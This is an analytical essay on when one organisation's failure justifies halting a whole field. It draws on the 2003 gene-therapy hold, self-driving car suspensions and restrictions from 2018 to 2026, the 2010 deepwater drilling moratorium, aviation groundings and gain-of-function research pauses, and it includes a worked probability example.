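### Leukaemia and the hold of 2003

In April 2000, while the Pennsylvania trials were on hold, Alain Fischer's team at the Necker hospital in Paris reported gene therapy's first convincing success. The patients were baby boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID), who are born almost without an immune system. The doctors took blood stem cells from each boy's bone marrow, added the missing gene and returned the cells. Four of the first five gained normal or nearly normal immune function.

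Fischer's team used a retrovirus, which inserts its genes into the cell's chromosomes. This makes the treatment last, because the cell copies the new gene whenever it divides. But the researchers could not control where the gene landed. In some cells it landed near a gene that promotes growth and switched it on, and those cells multiplied and caused leukaemia. Gelsinger's treatment used an adenovirus, which does not insert itself in this way, so fixing what killed him would not have prevented these leukaemias.

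Doctors identified the first leukaemia in August 2002, in a three-year-old. The FDA stopped the few American trials that most resembled the French one. Germany went further after the same single case. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), which regulates such treatments there, announced after a meeting of experts in September that no more patients should receive cells modified with retroviruses until further decisions were made.

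The FDA learned of a second case on 20 December 2002 (Science, 2003). On 14 January 2003 it put on hold every active US trial that used retroviruses to add genes to blood stem cells. The hold stopped researchers from enrolling new patients (BioWorld, 2003). Pollack (2003), in *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*, counted 27 trials with several hundred patients and called the hold the largest action of its kind in gene therapy. Noguchi said that the FDA had no evidence that anyone in those trials was at risk.

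The FDA's advisers met at the end of February and recommended stricter limits for the trials that most resembled the French one. California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials* reports that they wanted the two planned X-SCID trials to accept only patients with no other options. They advised letting the 27 less similar trials resume if volunteers were warned about leukaemia and doctors monitored them for it. The FDA eased the hold in April, about three months after imposing it.

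This halt was much closer to sector-wide than anything that followed Gelsinger's death. It stopped organisations whose own patients had shown no sign of harm, because of an accident at a hospital in another country. It covered all research on adding genes to blood stem cells with retroviruses, but only a small part of gene therapy as a whole, since trials with adenovirus and other carriers could continue. The less famous incident led to the broader halt, probably because the FDA could see exactly which feature the trials had in common.

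At least five of the 20 boys treated in Paris and in a similar London trial eventually developed leukaemia, and one of them died. The second case of leukaemia was not a coincidence, and the FDA was right to take it seriously. Still, most of the boys survived with working immune systems, and a permanent ban would have denied later patients that benefit.

### Was there a lost decade?

The number of new gene therapy trials stopped growing after Gelsinger's death, but it did not collapse. The *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s register of trials worldwide lists only one or two new trials in 1990, roughly 115 in 1999, a little under 100 in 2000, and between about 80 and 120 a year for the rest of the decade. People who say that the death set gene therapy back a decade usually mean that money and talent left.

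Trial counts can hide a decline, because a trial with six patients counts the same as one with 200, but nearly all trials were already small before the death. Raub told the Senate in May 2000 that 89% of American trials had been first-stage safety studies and only 1% had reached the final stage, in which researchers test whether a treatment works.

Gene therapy had so few late-stage trials in 1999 that it was not about to produce many approved treatments, with or without Gelsinger's death. The slow approvals that followed are therefore weak evidence of a lost decade. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, but Europe did not approve its first gene therapy until 2012, and the United States did not until 2017.

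The death's effect on funding is harder to isolate. Biotechnology shares began a long fall in March 2000, along with other technology shares, so the death, the market or both may explain why a gene therapy company could not raise money in 2001. NIH had begun to question its own spending on gene therapy well before either event.

Wilson has argued that the field was heading for trouble anyway, because enthusiasm and investment had run far ahead of the science. He has an obvious interest in this view, but good evidence from before the death supports it. In 1995 a review for NIH by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky found that no gene therapy trial had definitively shown a benefit, and that every available carrier had shortcomings. W. French Anderson, who led the 1990 trial, told Thompson that after three or four years of excitement researchers realised that "nothing was really working at the clinical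 level".

The case for blaming the death rests on what changed soon after it. Volunteers stayed away, some hospitals paused their own studies, and one of the country's leading gene therapy institutes, with about 250 staff, stopped treating people. Jennifer Doudna's memory that scientists avoided the words "gene therapy" in grant applications is consistent with this. But the leukaemia cases later frightened people too, so her memory, even if accurate, is not enough to establish which incident caused the long period of caution.

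Wilson is probably right about the lack of treatments and wrong if he means that the death made little difference. Better carriers would have taken years to develop in any case. Wilson's own laboratory, which was no longer running human trials, found some of the most useful ones in the early 2000s among the adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), a different family from adenovirus. "Lost decade" therefore describes the mood better than the amount of research. But Gelsinger's death and the missing reports did make it harder to recruit patients and win trust during those years.

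### Deaths in 2025 and 2026

AAVs now carry many approved gene therapies, and at high doses they too can cause fatal reactions. One of these therapies is Elevidys, which the American company Sarepta sells for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. In March and June 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it. A third death from liver failure became public in July, that of a 51-year-old man in a trial of another Sarepta treatment that used the same carrier.

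On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the man's disease, on hold and asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying patients who could still walk, but agreed three days later. On 28 July the FDA said shipments to those patients could resume. In November it limited Elevidys to patients who could still walk and required the agency's most prominent safety warning. The FDA acted against Sarepta's products that shared a carrier and left other companies' AAV treatments on the market.

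The FDA's response to other cases was similarly narrow. When a patient died in a Rocket Pharmaceuticals trial for Danon disease, an inherited heart condition, in May 2025, the FDA stopped that trial and let it resume at a lower dose about three months later. In October it stopped two trials of an Intellia gene-editing treatment after a patient suffered severe liver damage; the patient later died. Intellia's late-stage trial for a different disease continued, although it used similar technology. In January 2026 the FDA stopped trials of two related Regenxbio treatments after a child who had received one of them developed a brain tumour.

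A general halt would do more harm now than in 1999, because the field is much larger and some patients could lose access to approved gene therapies. Regulators also know more about each carrier and can often identify the patients at greatest risk. But secrecy can still make an incident worse. Sarepta said that it had told the FDA about the 51-year-old's death in June, yet it left the death out of a major announcement to investors on 16 July. The news came out on 17 July, and the FDA asked the company to stop shipments on 18 July. Three deaths from liver failure were reason enough to act, but the omission also gave patients and investors reason to doubt the company's other statements.

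## Self-driving cars: which companies stopped after the 2018 crash

The FDA could halt gene therapy trials because each one needed its permission. In 2018 no American agency had that kind of control over self-driving cars. Federal testing guidance was voluntary, and Arizona required no application as long as somebody was in the car. When a test car killed a pedestrian there, most other companies could decide for themselves whether to keep testing.

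### The crash in Tempe

At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software hit her at 39 mph. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, described the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It switched several times between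 classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber had designed the system in that situation only to sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber was relying on the safety driver to brake. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was in control. In simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph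 in the other three.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings, and it had no safety department. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk with drugs in her blood, and Arizona's poor supervision of the testing.

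Most of these faults were specific to Uber, but any company that asks a person to watch a machine that usually works can expect that person to get bored and lose attention. The NTSB published its findings 20 months after the crash, so in March 2018 other companies had to decide whether to stop without knowing which of Uber's problems they shared.

### Who stopped, and who kept driving

| Company | What it stopped | Reason given | When it restarted |
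|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | All self-driving tests on public roads, in the Phoenix area, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto | To review its testing procedures and organisation | 20 December 2018, in Pittsburgh only |
| Toyota | Tests of its hands-off system on US public roads | The possible emotional effect on its test drivers | Set no date |
| Nvidia | Self-driving tests on public roads | To learn from the crash | Set no date |
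| nuTonomy and Optimus Ride | Tests on Boston's public streets | The city asked them to | Boston let them restart after about a week |
| Waymo, GM, Ford and BMW | Nothing | | |

Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars on 19 March, the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there, but the order applied only to Uber. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept carrying passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix. In December 2018 it began charging some of them, in an area that included Tempe.

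Accounts of Toyota's halt differ. AFP reported that it extended to Japan, while Gardner Web's *Toyota Suspends U.S. Tests of Self-Driving Cars* said that tests on Japanese public roads would continue. The same article reported that Ford and General Motors would continue testing as before. Hawkins's *Toyota will test self-driving car ‘edge cases’ at new proving ground* reported that more than a month later, Toyota's self-driving cars were still off American public roads, and the company announced a 60-acre closed site in Michigan for testing them in dangerous situations.

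Nvidia had a more direct reason for concern than Toyota, because it supplied chips for Uber's cars. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Pauses Self-Driving Vehicle Testing* noted, however, that the Uber car was not using Nvidia's driving system. Nvidia kept its human-driven cars on the road to collect data. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had stopped testing a day or two after the crash became news, several days before the press learned of the suspension. A company can evidently suspend its tests without outsiders noticing, and could presumably restart them unnoticed too.

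Boston came closest to a moratorium, although a very small one. Mayor Marty Walsh put the city's testing programme on hold "for a couple of days" to see what was going on, according to WBUR's *Boston's Walsh Puts Self-Driving Vehicle Tests On Hold After Arizona Fatality* (2018). The hold covered companies that had done nothing wrong, and one authority decided when it would end. The city reviewed their safety procedures and let them resume with their existing precautions, including emergency braking on every car, CBS News reported in *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston*. The review could show that the local companies were being careful, but not whether they shared the flaw that had killed Herzberg, because nobody had yet identified it.

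Boston also had little testing to halt. According to Bisnow, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride had together driven fewer than 1,000 miles there. By June the city was allowing nuTonomy to test in a larger area.

NuTonomy had kept testing after an earlier Uber crash in Tempe, in March 2017. Nobody was seriously injured in that crash, but Uber suspended its Arizona tests. Government Technology's *NuTonomy Continues Self-Driving Testing After Driverless Uber Crash* reported that nuTonomy's chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, saw no need to do the same in Boston. The company may have stopped in 2018 because somebody had died or because the city asked it to.

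Uber resumed testing cautiously, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices. Each car had two employees in front, Volvo's braking system switched on and a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash. The cars drove only in daylight, on weekdays and in good weather, according to the Associated Press's *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018). The software no longer waited a second before emergency braking. Uber never resumed testing in Tempe, where it had closed its operation in May 2018, and it regained a permit to test in California only in 2020.

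### Did the sector slow down?

California is the best place to check, because it makes companies report how far their test cars drive. Cars with a safety driver covered about 2.05 million miles there in the year to November 2018, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2019), up from about 500,000 the year before. They covered 2.88 million miles in the year to November 2019.

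These figures rule out a general halt, but not smaller ones. The first reporting year includes more than three months before the crash. Waymo drove 1.2 million of that year's miles and GM's self-driving company, Cruise, drove 447,621, according to Smart Cities Dive, so the two accounted for about four-fifths of the total. A dozen small companies could have stopped testing for months without changing the total much.

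California received reports from 48 companies that had held testing permits since before 2018. The state had 62 permit holders by February 2019 and 64 a year later. But California DMV (2020) found that 24 permit holders had done no testing on the state's public roads in the latest reporting year.

Investors also kept funding self-driving cars after the crash. At the end of May 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, and in October Honda pledged $2.75 billion. Toyota, which had taken its own self-driving cars off the road because of Uber's crash, agreed in August to invest $500 million in Uber. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank promised another $1 billion for Uber's self-driving unit, according to Toyota Research Institute.

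After the crash, more US drivers told AAA, the American motoring organisation, that they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and was still 71% the following January. Herzberg's death was probably not the only reason, because a Tesla driver using the company's Autopilot system died in California five days later, and that crash was also in the news. The share had been even higher in early 2017, at 78%, before either crash.

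Only part of the sector therefore paused. One leading company stopped for nine months and a few others for shorter or unknown periods, while total testing grew. It might have grown faster without the crash. Cruise, for example, had planned to launch a taxi service in 2019 but postponed it that July, saying it needed more testing. For people who argue that slow deployment leads to more deaths, delays like that one should be a bigger concern than the 2018 suspensions. But Cruise had plenty of technical reasons to wait, and nobody can say how much Herzberg's death contributed.

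### Why the suspensions did not add up to a moratorium

Each company that stopped in 2018 chose its own terms, unlike the biologists of 1974, who had a common list of experiments to defer. The companies were also waiting for different things. Toyota was waiting for its test drivers to recover, which might have taken two weeks. Nvidia wanted to learn from the crash, which could have taken until the NTSB finished its investigation. Uber was waiting for its own reviews and for Pennsylvania's approval. Nobody was responsible for deciding that self-driving tests in general were safe enough to resume, so the public could learn almost nothing about the other companies when one resumed testing.

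Toyota and Nvidia could restart testing whenever they liked, and they had little reason to wait for each other while Waymo and Cruise were adding hundreds of thousands of miles. A company can maintain a suspension like this for as long as it has its own reasons to, but the suspension puts no pressure on a competitor that considers its cars safer than Uber's.

Such suspensions are a poor way to hold back a whole sector, but they do have some use. They take effect within a day or two, before a regulator could investigate, and Uber used its nine-month suspension to fix real faults.

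### Cruise in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the taxi to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise met California's DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the company had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to show all of it but probably had trouble with their internet connection. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud, intending to rely on the video.

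On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise could still legally test in California with safety drivers. Two days later it took its driverless cars off the road in every other state, and in November it stopped its supervised tests. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report, which also left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service that December.

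California let Cruise's competitors keep operating. Waymo continued to run in San Francisco, and in March 2024 the state let it expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Cruise had withheld facts, which gave officials a reason to distrust Cruise but not Waymo. In gene therapy, by contrast, failures to report had been widespread, so they damaged trust in the whole field.

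Test mileage is harder to interpret this time. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) gives a total of 9.07 million miles for the year to November 2023. The total fell by about half the next year, but Cruise was gone by then and Waymo had moved much of its driving from testing to commercial service, which companies do not have to include in these reports. The drop therefore does not necessarily show that the whole sector was retreating. The total was above 9 million again in the year to November 2025.

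### China's restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Chinese officials have been more willing to restrict a whole industry after one company's accident. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three students. The car was using assisted driving, in which the software steers and controls the speed but the driver must stay alert. The car warned of an obstacle near roadworks, and the driver took over only seconds before it hit a barrier.

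In April the industry ministry summoned about 60 representatives of carmakers. It told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do, advertise them as "autonomous driving", or test unfinished software on customers. The rules restricted every carmaker, not only Xiaomi, but they didn't stop companies from selling cars with assisted driving or owners from using it.

The response to a breakdown in 2026 went further, although nobody was hurt. On the evening of 31 March, a system fault caused more than 100 driverless taxis run by the internet company Baidu to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Some passengers were stranded on main roads. Baidu suspended its service across the city the next day.

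By late April China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles to any company, according to people familiar with the decision cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Three agencies also told cities with such vehicles to review their safety arrangements. Companies could not add taxis to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand to other cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze also covered Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not been involved in the outage. Taxis that already had licences could stay on the road, except Baidu's in Wuhan.

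*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China was granting permission again by 23 July, about three months after the freeze became known. Momenta, another developer, obtained a licence to test in Shenzhen. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026) reports that Baidu's cars reappeared in some of Wuhan's outer districts in early August, but that a month later the company had still not published the cause of the fault or what it had changed. In October the carmaker XPENG received approval for taxi trials throughout Guangzhou.

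This is the nearest thing to a sector-wide moratorium in the history of self-driving cars. After one company's failure, no company was allowed to expand. It falls short of the strict definition because the government did not announce it, and the three ministries did not reply when Reuters asked about it. The public never learned the condition for restarting either, so outsiders could not judge whether the companies had met it or officials had decided that enough time had passed.

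China froze every company's licences after Baidu's cars stopped, whereas Arizona stopped only Uber after the Tempe crash in March 2018. This difference probably has more to do with the governments than with uncertainty about the cause. China's ministries could instruct every city at once and could stop companies from expanding without taking any cars off the road. Arizona's governor had authority in only one state and had spent years attracting these companies. Uncertainty might still explain China's freeze, because if officials did not know why Baidu's cars had stopped, they could not rule out the same fault elsewhere, but nobody knew the cause of the Tempe crash either when Arizona stopped Uber.

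### Waymo's freeway ban in November 2026

In November 2026 California again acted against a single company. After several Waymo taxis drove into active roadworks, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Dnistran reported in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. On 17 November Waymo said it had also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country, where the order did not apply. Its taxis kept running on city streets.

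Like Cruise in 2023, Waymo stopped operating in more of the country than the order required, but no other company had to stop. Waymo was by then the largest robotaxi company in the world, so its halt affected far more passengers than all the 2018 suspensions combined.

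## When one failure is evidence about a whole field

After Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan, China froze expansion by every robotaxi company, while California barred only Waymo from its freeways. Halting everyone makes most sense when several organisations may share a flaw, called a *common cause*, because one failure is then evidence that others are more likely than people had thought. The FDA acted on this reasoning in 2003, when it stopped American trials that used the same type of virus as the French treatment after patients in France developed leukaemia.

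### The argument for stopping everyone

The argument for halting a whole field after one failure has four premises: the cause of the failure could recur, other organisations probably share it, a repeat would do great harm, and stopping until somebody finds the cause would do less harm than carrying on.

A similar accident can happen without every detail being the same. Uber's crash in Tempe involved faulty software, delayed braking and a distracted safety driver, and any other company that relied on a bored safety driver had at least one of those problems. Still, accidents often happen only when several things go wrong at once, and the same combination may never recur. Some failures will also happen however well people run an activity, and an industry that stopped after each one would get little done.

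Organisations can share a flaw because they buy from the same supplier, copy the same method or follow the same inadequate rules. AI companies that train their models in similar ways may share flaws too. The main objection to judging a field by one failure is that the first organisation to fail is often the most careless. The University of Pennsylvania team had kept treating volunteers after reactions that should have stopped its trial, which was better evidence about that team than about gene therapy.

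Still, a careless company can have the same flaw as its competitors. Cruise was responsible for its own misleading crash report, but Waymo's software made a mistake similar to the one Cruise's made. Eight months after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier into five parked vehicles. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that both cars moved after a collision when they should have stayed put.

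The size of the possible harm matters because it can make up for a low probability. Another crash like the one in Tempe would probably have killed one person, while an escaped pandemic virus could kill millions. The objection is that this reasoning makes halts too easy to justify, because somebody can nearly always describe a catastrophe, even though there may be little evidence for how likely it is.

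The harm from a halt depends heavily on how long the investigation takes, which nobody knows at the start. The NTSB needed 20 months to publish its findings on the Tempe crash. During a long halt, staff leave, patients miss treatment and work moves abroad, so a halt may be justified for a month but not for two years.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the companies in an industry share a dangerous flaw. Each company has a 20% chance of a serious failure in any year if the flaw exists, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Now suppose one company has such a failure.

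In 1,000 such industries, the companies would share the flaw in 100, and this company would fail in 20 of those. It would also fail in 18 of the other 900. The company would therefore fail in 38 industries, and 20 of those, or about 53%, would have the shared flaw.

Investigators then find evidence, such as a botched repair at the company that failed, that is ten times more likely if the cause was local. If they would find such evidence in all 18 industries without the shared flaw, they would find it in only 2 of the 20 with the flaw. That leaves 20 industries, 2 of which have the flaw, so the chance of a shared flaw is back to 10%.

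| What is known | Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that a given competitor fails within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 3.8% |
| One company has failed | 53% | 11.5% |
| One has failed, and a finding is ten times likelier under a local cause | 10% | 3.8% |
| One has failed, and a finding is ten times likelier under a shared flaw | 92% | 18.5% |

Suppose a second failure would cost $1 billion. Just after the first failure, each competitor that carries on for a month adds an expected loss of about $10 million. After the reassuring finding, that falls to about $3 million. If stopping costs each company $5 million a month, they should all stop at first and restart when the finding is available. If the finding instead implicated one component, only the companies that use it would need to stay stopped. This assumes that companies would fix a shared flaw before restarting, since otherwise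 the halt would only postpone the next failure.

The argument therefore supports a short halt that starts broad and narrows as investigators report findings. It does not support keeping the halt broad for a fixed period, or continuing it while nobody is investigating.

The result depends a good deal on the initial estimate. Someone who put the chance of a shared flaw at 1% before the failure would raise it only to about 9% afterward. Two people can therefore agree about what happened in an accident and still disagree about whether to stop the industry.

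The 53% figure also does not account for the other companies' records. If five competitors have each operated for a year without a failure, the chance of a shared flaw falls to about 29%, and eleven such years bring it back to roughly 10%. One failure is therefore much stronger evidence of a shared flaw in a new technology, which has few clean years to offset it, than in an old one. But clean years are weaker evidence if the flaw is in a backup device that companies rarely need.

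### The drilling moratorium in court

At least nineteen companies besides BP were operating deepwater rigs in the Gulf of Mexico when Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010. With the numbers above, a year without an accident at each of them would cut the chance of a shared flaw to about 2%. On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, nevertheless suspended new deepwater drilling by all of them for six months, including work on 33 wells that already had permits.

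Hornbeck Offshore Services and other companies that supplied the rigs with vessels and shipyards sued. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman (2010) blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He thought the government had assumed that every company was an imminent danger because one rig had failed, although nobody yet fully knew why it had failed.

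The law required the government to explain a rational connection between the facts and its order. Feldman found that the companies would probably succeed in showing that it had not done so, but he did not rule on whether a moratorium was wise.

There was some evidence of a shared flaw. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well, and its shear rams are blades that should cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. One study had tested rams from six rigs, and the rams from three rigs failed to cut their pipe samples. In a follow-up with several models of ram, 7.5% of 214 attempts failed. Feldman replied that flaws in some equipment did not mean that all of it was flawed, and that he could not see how the studies justified a halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet.

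Feldman dismissed the tests too quickly. Other rigs relied on the same type of device as a last defence, and Deepwater Horizon's had failed to seal the well. The other companies' clean records were little reassurance, because a weak shear ram causes no trouble until the other defences have failed. Feldman noted that most of the other rigs had passed inspection since the explosion, but he conceded that this might not matter if the government's rules were inadequate. All the companies followed those rules, so inadequate rules would have been a common cause of failure.

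Feldman's criticism of the order's breadth was better supported. Salazar's report discussed the difficulty of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the order applied from 500 feet. The report also gave the impression that seven outside experts had endorsed its recommendations. Five of them, along with three other experts, publicly opposed the blanket moratorium. The draft they had reviewed would have stopped only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. Feldman also saw no sign that the department had considered suspending rigs individually until each complied with the new safety rules.

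The government also argued that the spill had stretched its resources too thin to cope with a second blowout. Feldman called this a "disturbing admission", but it is one of the better reasons for a halt because it doesn't depend on a shared flaw. While BP's well was still leaking, a second spill would have done more damage than usual, and that extra danger would pass once the clean-up crews were free. The companies' own plans were not reassuring. A week before the ruling, members of Congress had shown that five large oil companies had nearly identical spill plans, several of which discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.

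Environmental groups thought the ruling was reckless. In *Judge’s Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent*, the Center for Progressive Reform complained that Feldman had paid little attention to Congress's wish that drilling stop when the environment was in danger. Earthjustice lawyer David Guest answered the aeroplane question in the group's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*. If a 747 crashed, he said, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until investigators found the cause. But grounding 747s leaves other airliners flying, so his comparison best supports a halt for rigs with the same equipment.

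The second order came closer to that. An appeals court refused on 8 July to reinstate the first moratorium, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). Four days later Salazar issued a new one that defined the rigs by type of blowout preventer instead of water depth. In practice it covered most of the same rigs, but the department gave much fuller reasons for it.

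The following January, a national commission appointed by President Obama concluded that the root causes of the disaster were systemic and that it might well happen again without reform. Salazar was therefore probably right that the danger went beyond BP, though his department had not shown this in May.

### How aviation limits its halts

Aviation regulators usually have an easier job, because they know which aircraft have which parts. In June 2009 Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Brazil, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had held the aircraft in a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

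Searchers took two years to find the fuselage of Air France Flight 447 on the ocean floor, so regulators had to act before they knew the full cause of the crash. The aircraft had sent automatic messages about inconsistent speed readings, and A330s had had trouble with ice in their speed sensors before. Within three months of the crash, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the suspect type of sensor, but they did not ground the A330.

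The response widened as investigators learned more, though there was no general halt. According to Issues in Science and Technology, other manufacturers tested their own sensors in icy conditions, and airline pilots around the world had to train for stalls at high altitude. The training requirement had to be much wider than the sensor order, which applied only to aircraft that carried the part, because any airline's pilots might mishandle a stall.

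Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash. When a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US regulator reminded pilots how to respond to the suspected fault and let the model keep flying. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, and within three days most of the world had grounded the model. Tracking data suggested both aircraft had climbed and dived similarly. In the worked example, a second company's failure would raise the chance of a shared flaw from 53% to 92%.

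The main technical cause of the 737 MAX crashes was software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Every MAX had this software but older 737s did not, so the older models could keep flying. The US grounding lasted 20 months, while Boeing redesigned the software and regulators reviewed it. Grounding all airliners for that long would have been unacceptable, and the evidence did not justify it.

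*A Crash Course for Robotaxis* proposes something similar for self-driving cars. If one company's car behaved dangerously, US regulators could order every other company to test for the same behaviour and prove by a deadline that they had fixed it. The order would describe the behaviour rather than the software, because each company writes its own. This would have worked well after the dragging accident, because Waymo could have checked what its cars did after a collision without taking them off the road. It would have been less useful just after the Tempe crash, when nobody outside Uber knew what to test for.

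### Virus research after the accidents of 2014

The American pause in virus research funding is a harder case, because the accidents before it happened in laboratories doing different work. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, moved anthrax samples to less secure laboratories, believing that acid had killed the bacteria. Bacteria then grew on a test plate. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 employees. Nobody fell ill, and later tests suggested that the bacteria they had moved were probably dead.

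Two more lapses soon came to light. Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to the agriculture department. Scientific American reported that six-decade-old vials of smallpox virus turned up on 1 July in a cold room on the NIH campus.

Frieden had good reason to suspect a common cause within his own agency. The anthrax laboratory had sent out live bacteria in 2006, and so had a CDC laboratory that worked on botulism. On 11 July he stopped all the CDC's high-security laboratories from sending out biological material. Each could resume transfers once it had corrected its procedures and a working group had approved them. This is close to the halt that the worked example supports, since it covered every laboratory that might share the fault and let them resume one at a time.

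The funding pause of October 2014 was less closely related to the accidents. It applied only to certain gain-of-function experiments (those that give an organism new or stronger abilities) on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) said the accidents had led the government to reassess the risks and benefits. None of the accidents had happened in such an experiment, and the pause did not stop funding for anthrax research.

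Supporters of the pause argued that if the CDC could make such mistakes, any laboratory could, and that a mistake with an enhanced virus might start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who supported restrictions, said, "Accident after accident has been the result of human mistakes." Human error is a plausible common cause. But Frieden's list of earlier lapses shows that the problem was already known in 2014, so the new accidents should have changed the estimated risk only slightly. The argument for the pause depended much more on the harm an enhanced virus could do, which scientists had debated for years.

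The pause affected few projects. The U.S. Government (2014) initially identified 18 that it might cover. The government stopped those it funded by contract but asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later put the number of paused projects at 21, of which 10 eventually received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

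The government meant its review to take 12 months, but it took 38. The pause could end only when there was a new policy for funding decisions, so no discovery about the accidents could have ended it early. Even if the CDC had improved all its laboratories, a flu researcher in another state would still have had to wait. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause that December, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals.

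### From a pause to a ban

The next halt came in May 2025, without a new laboratory accident, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. Scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, but suspicion that it did had increased the pressure for tighter rules. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) put the order into effect in June. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines for the policy had passed without one. About half of the 40 projects agencies paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), although the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

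The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, finally published on 20 July 2026, permanently bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and covers any disease-causing organism instead of three kinds of virus. The ban applies if an experiment has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline projects before an agency can fund them. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded research is still legal, but institutions that also receive federal money must report it.

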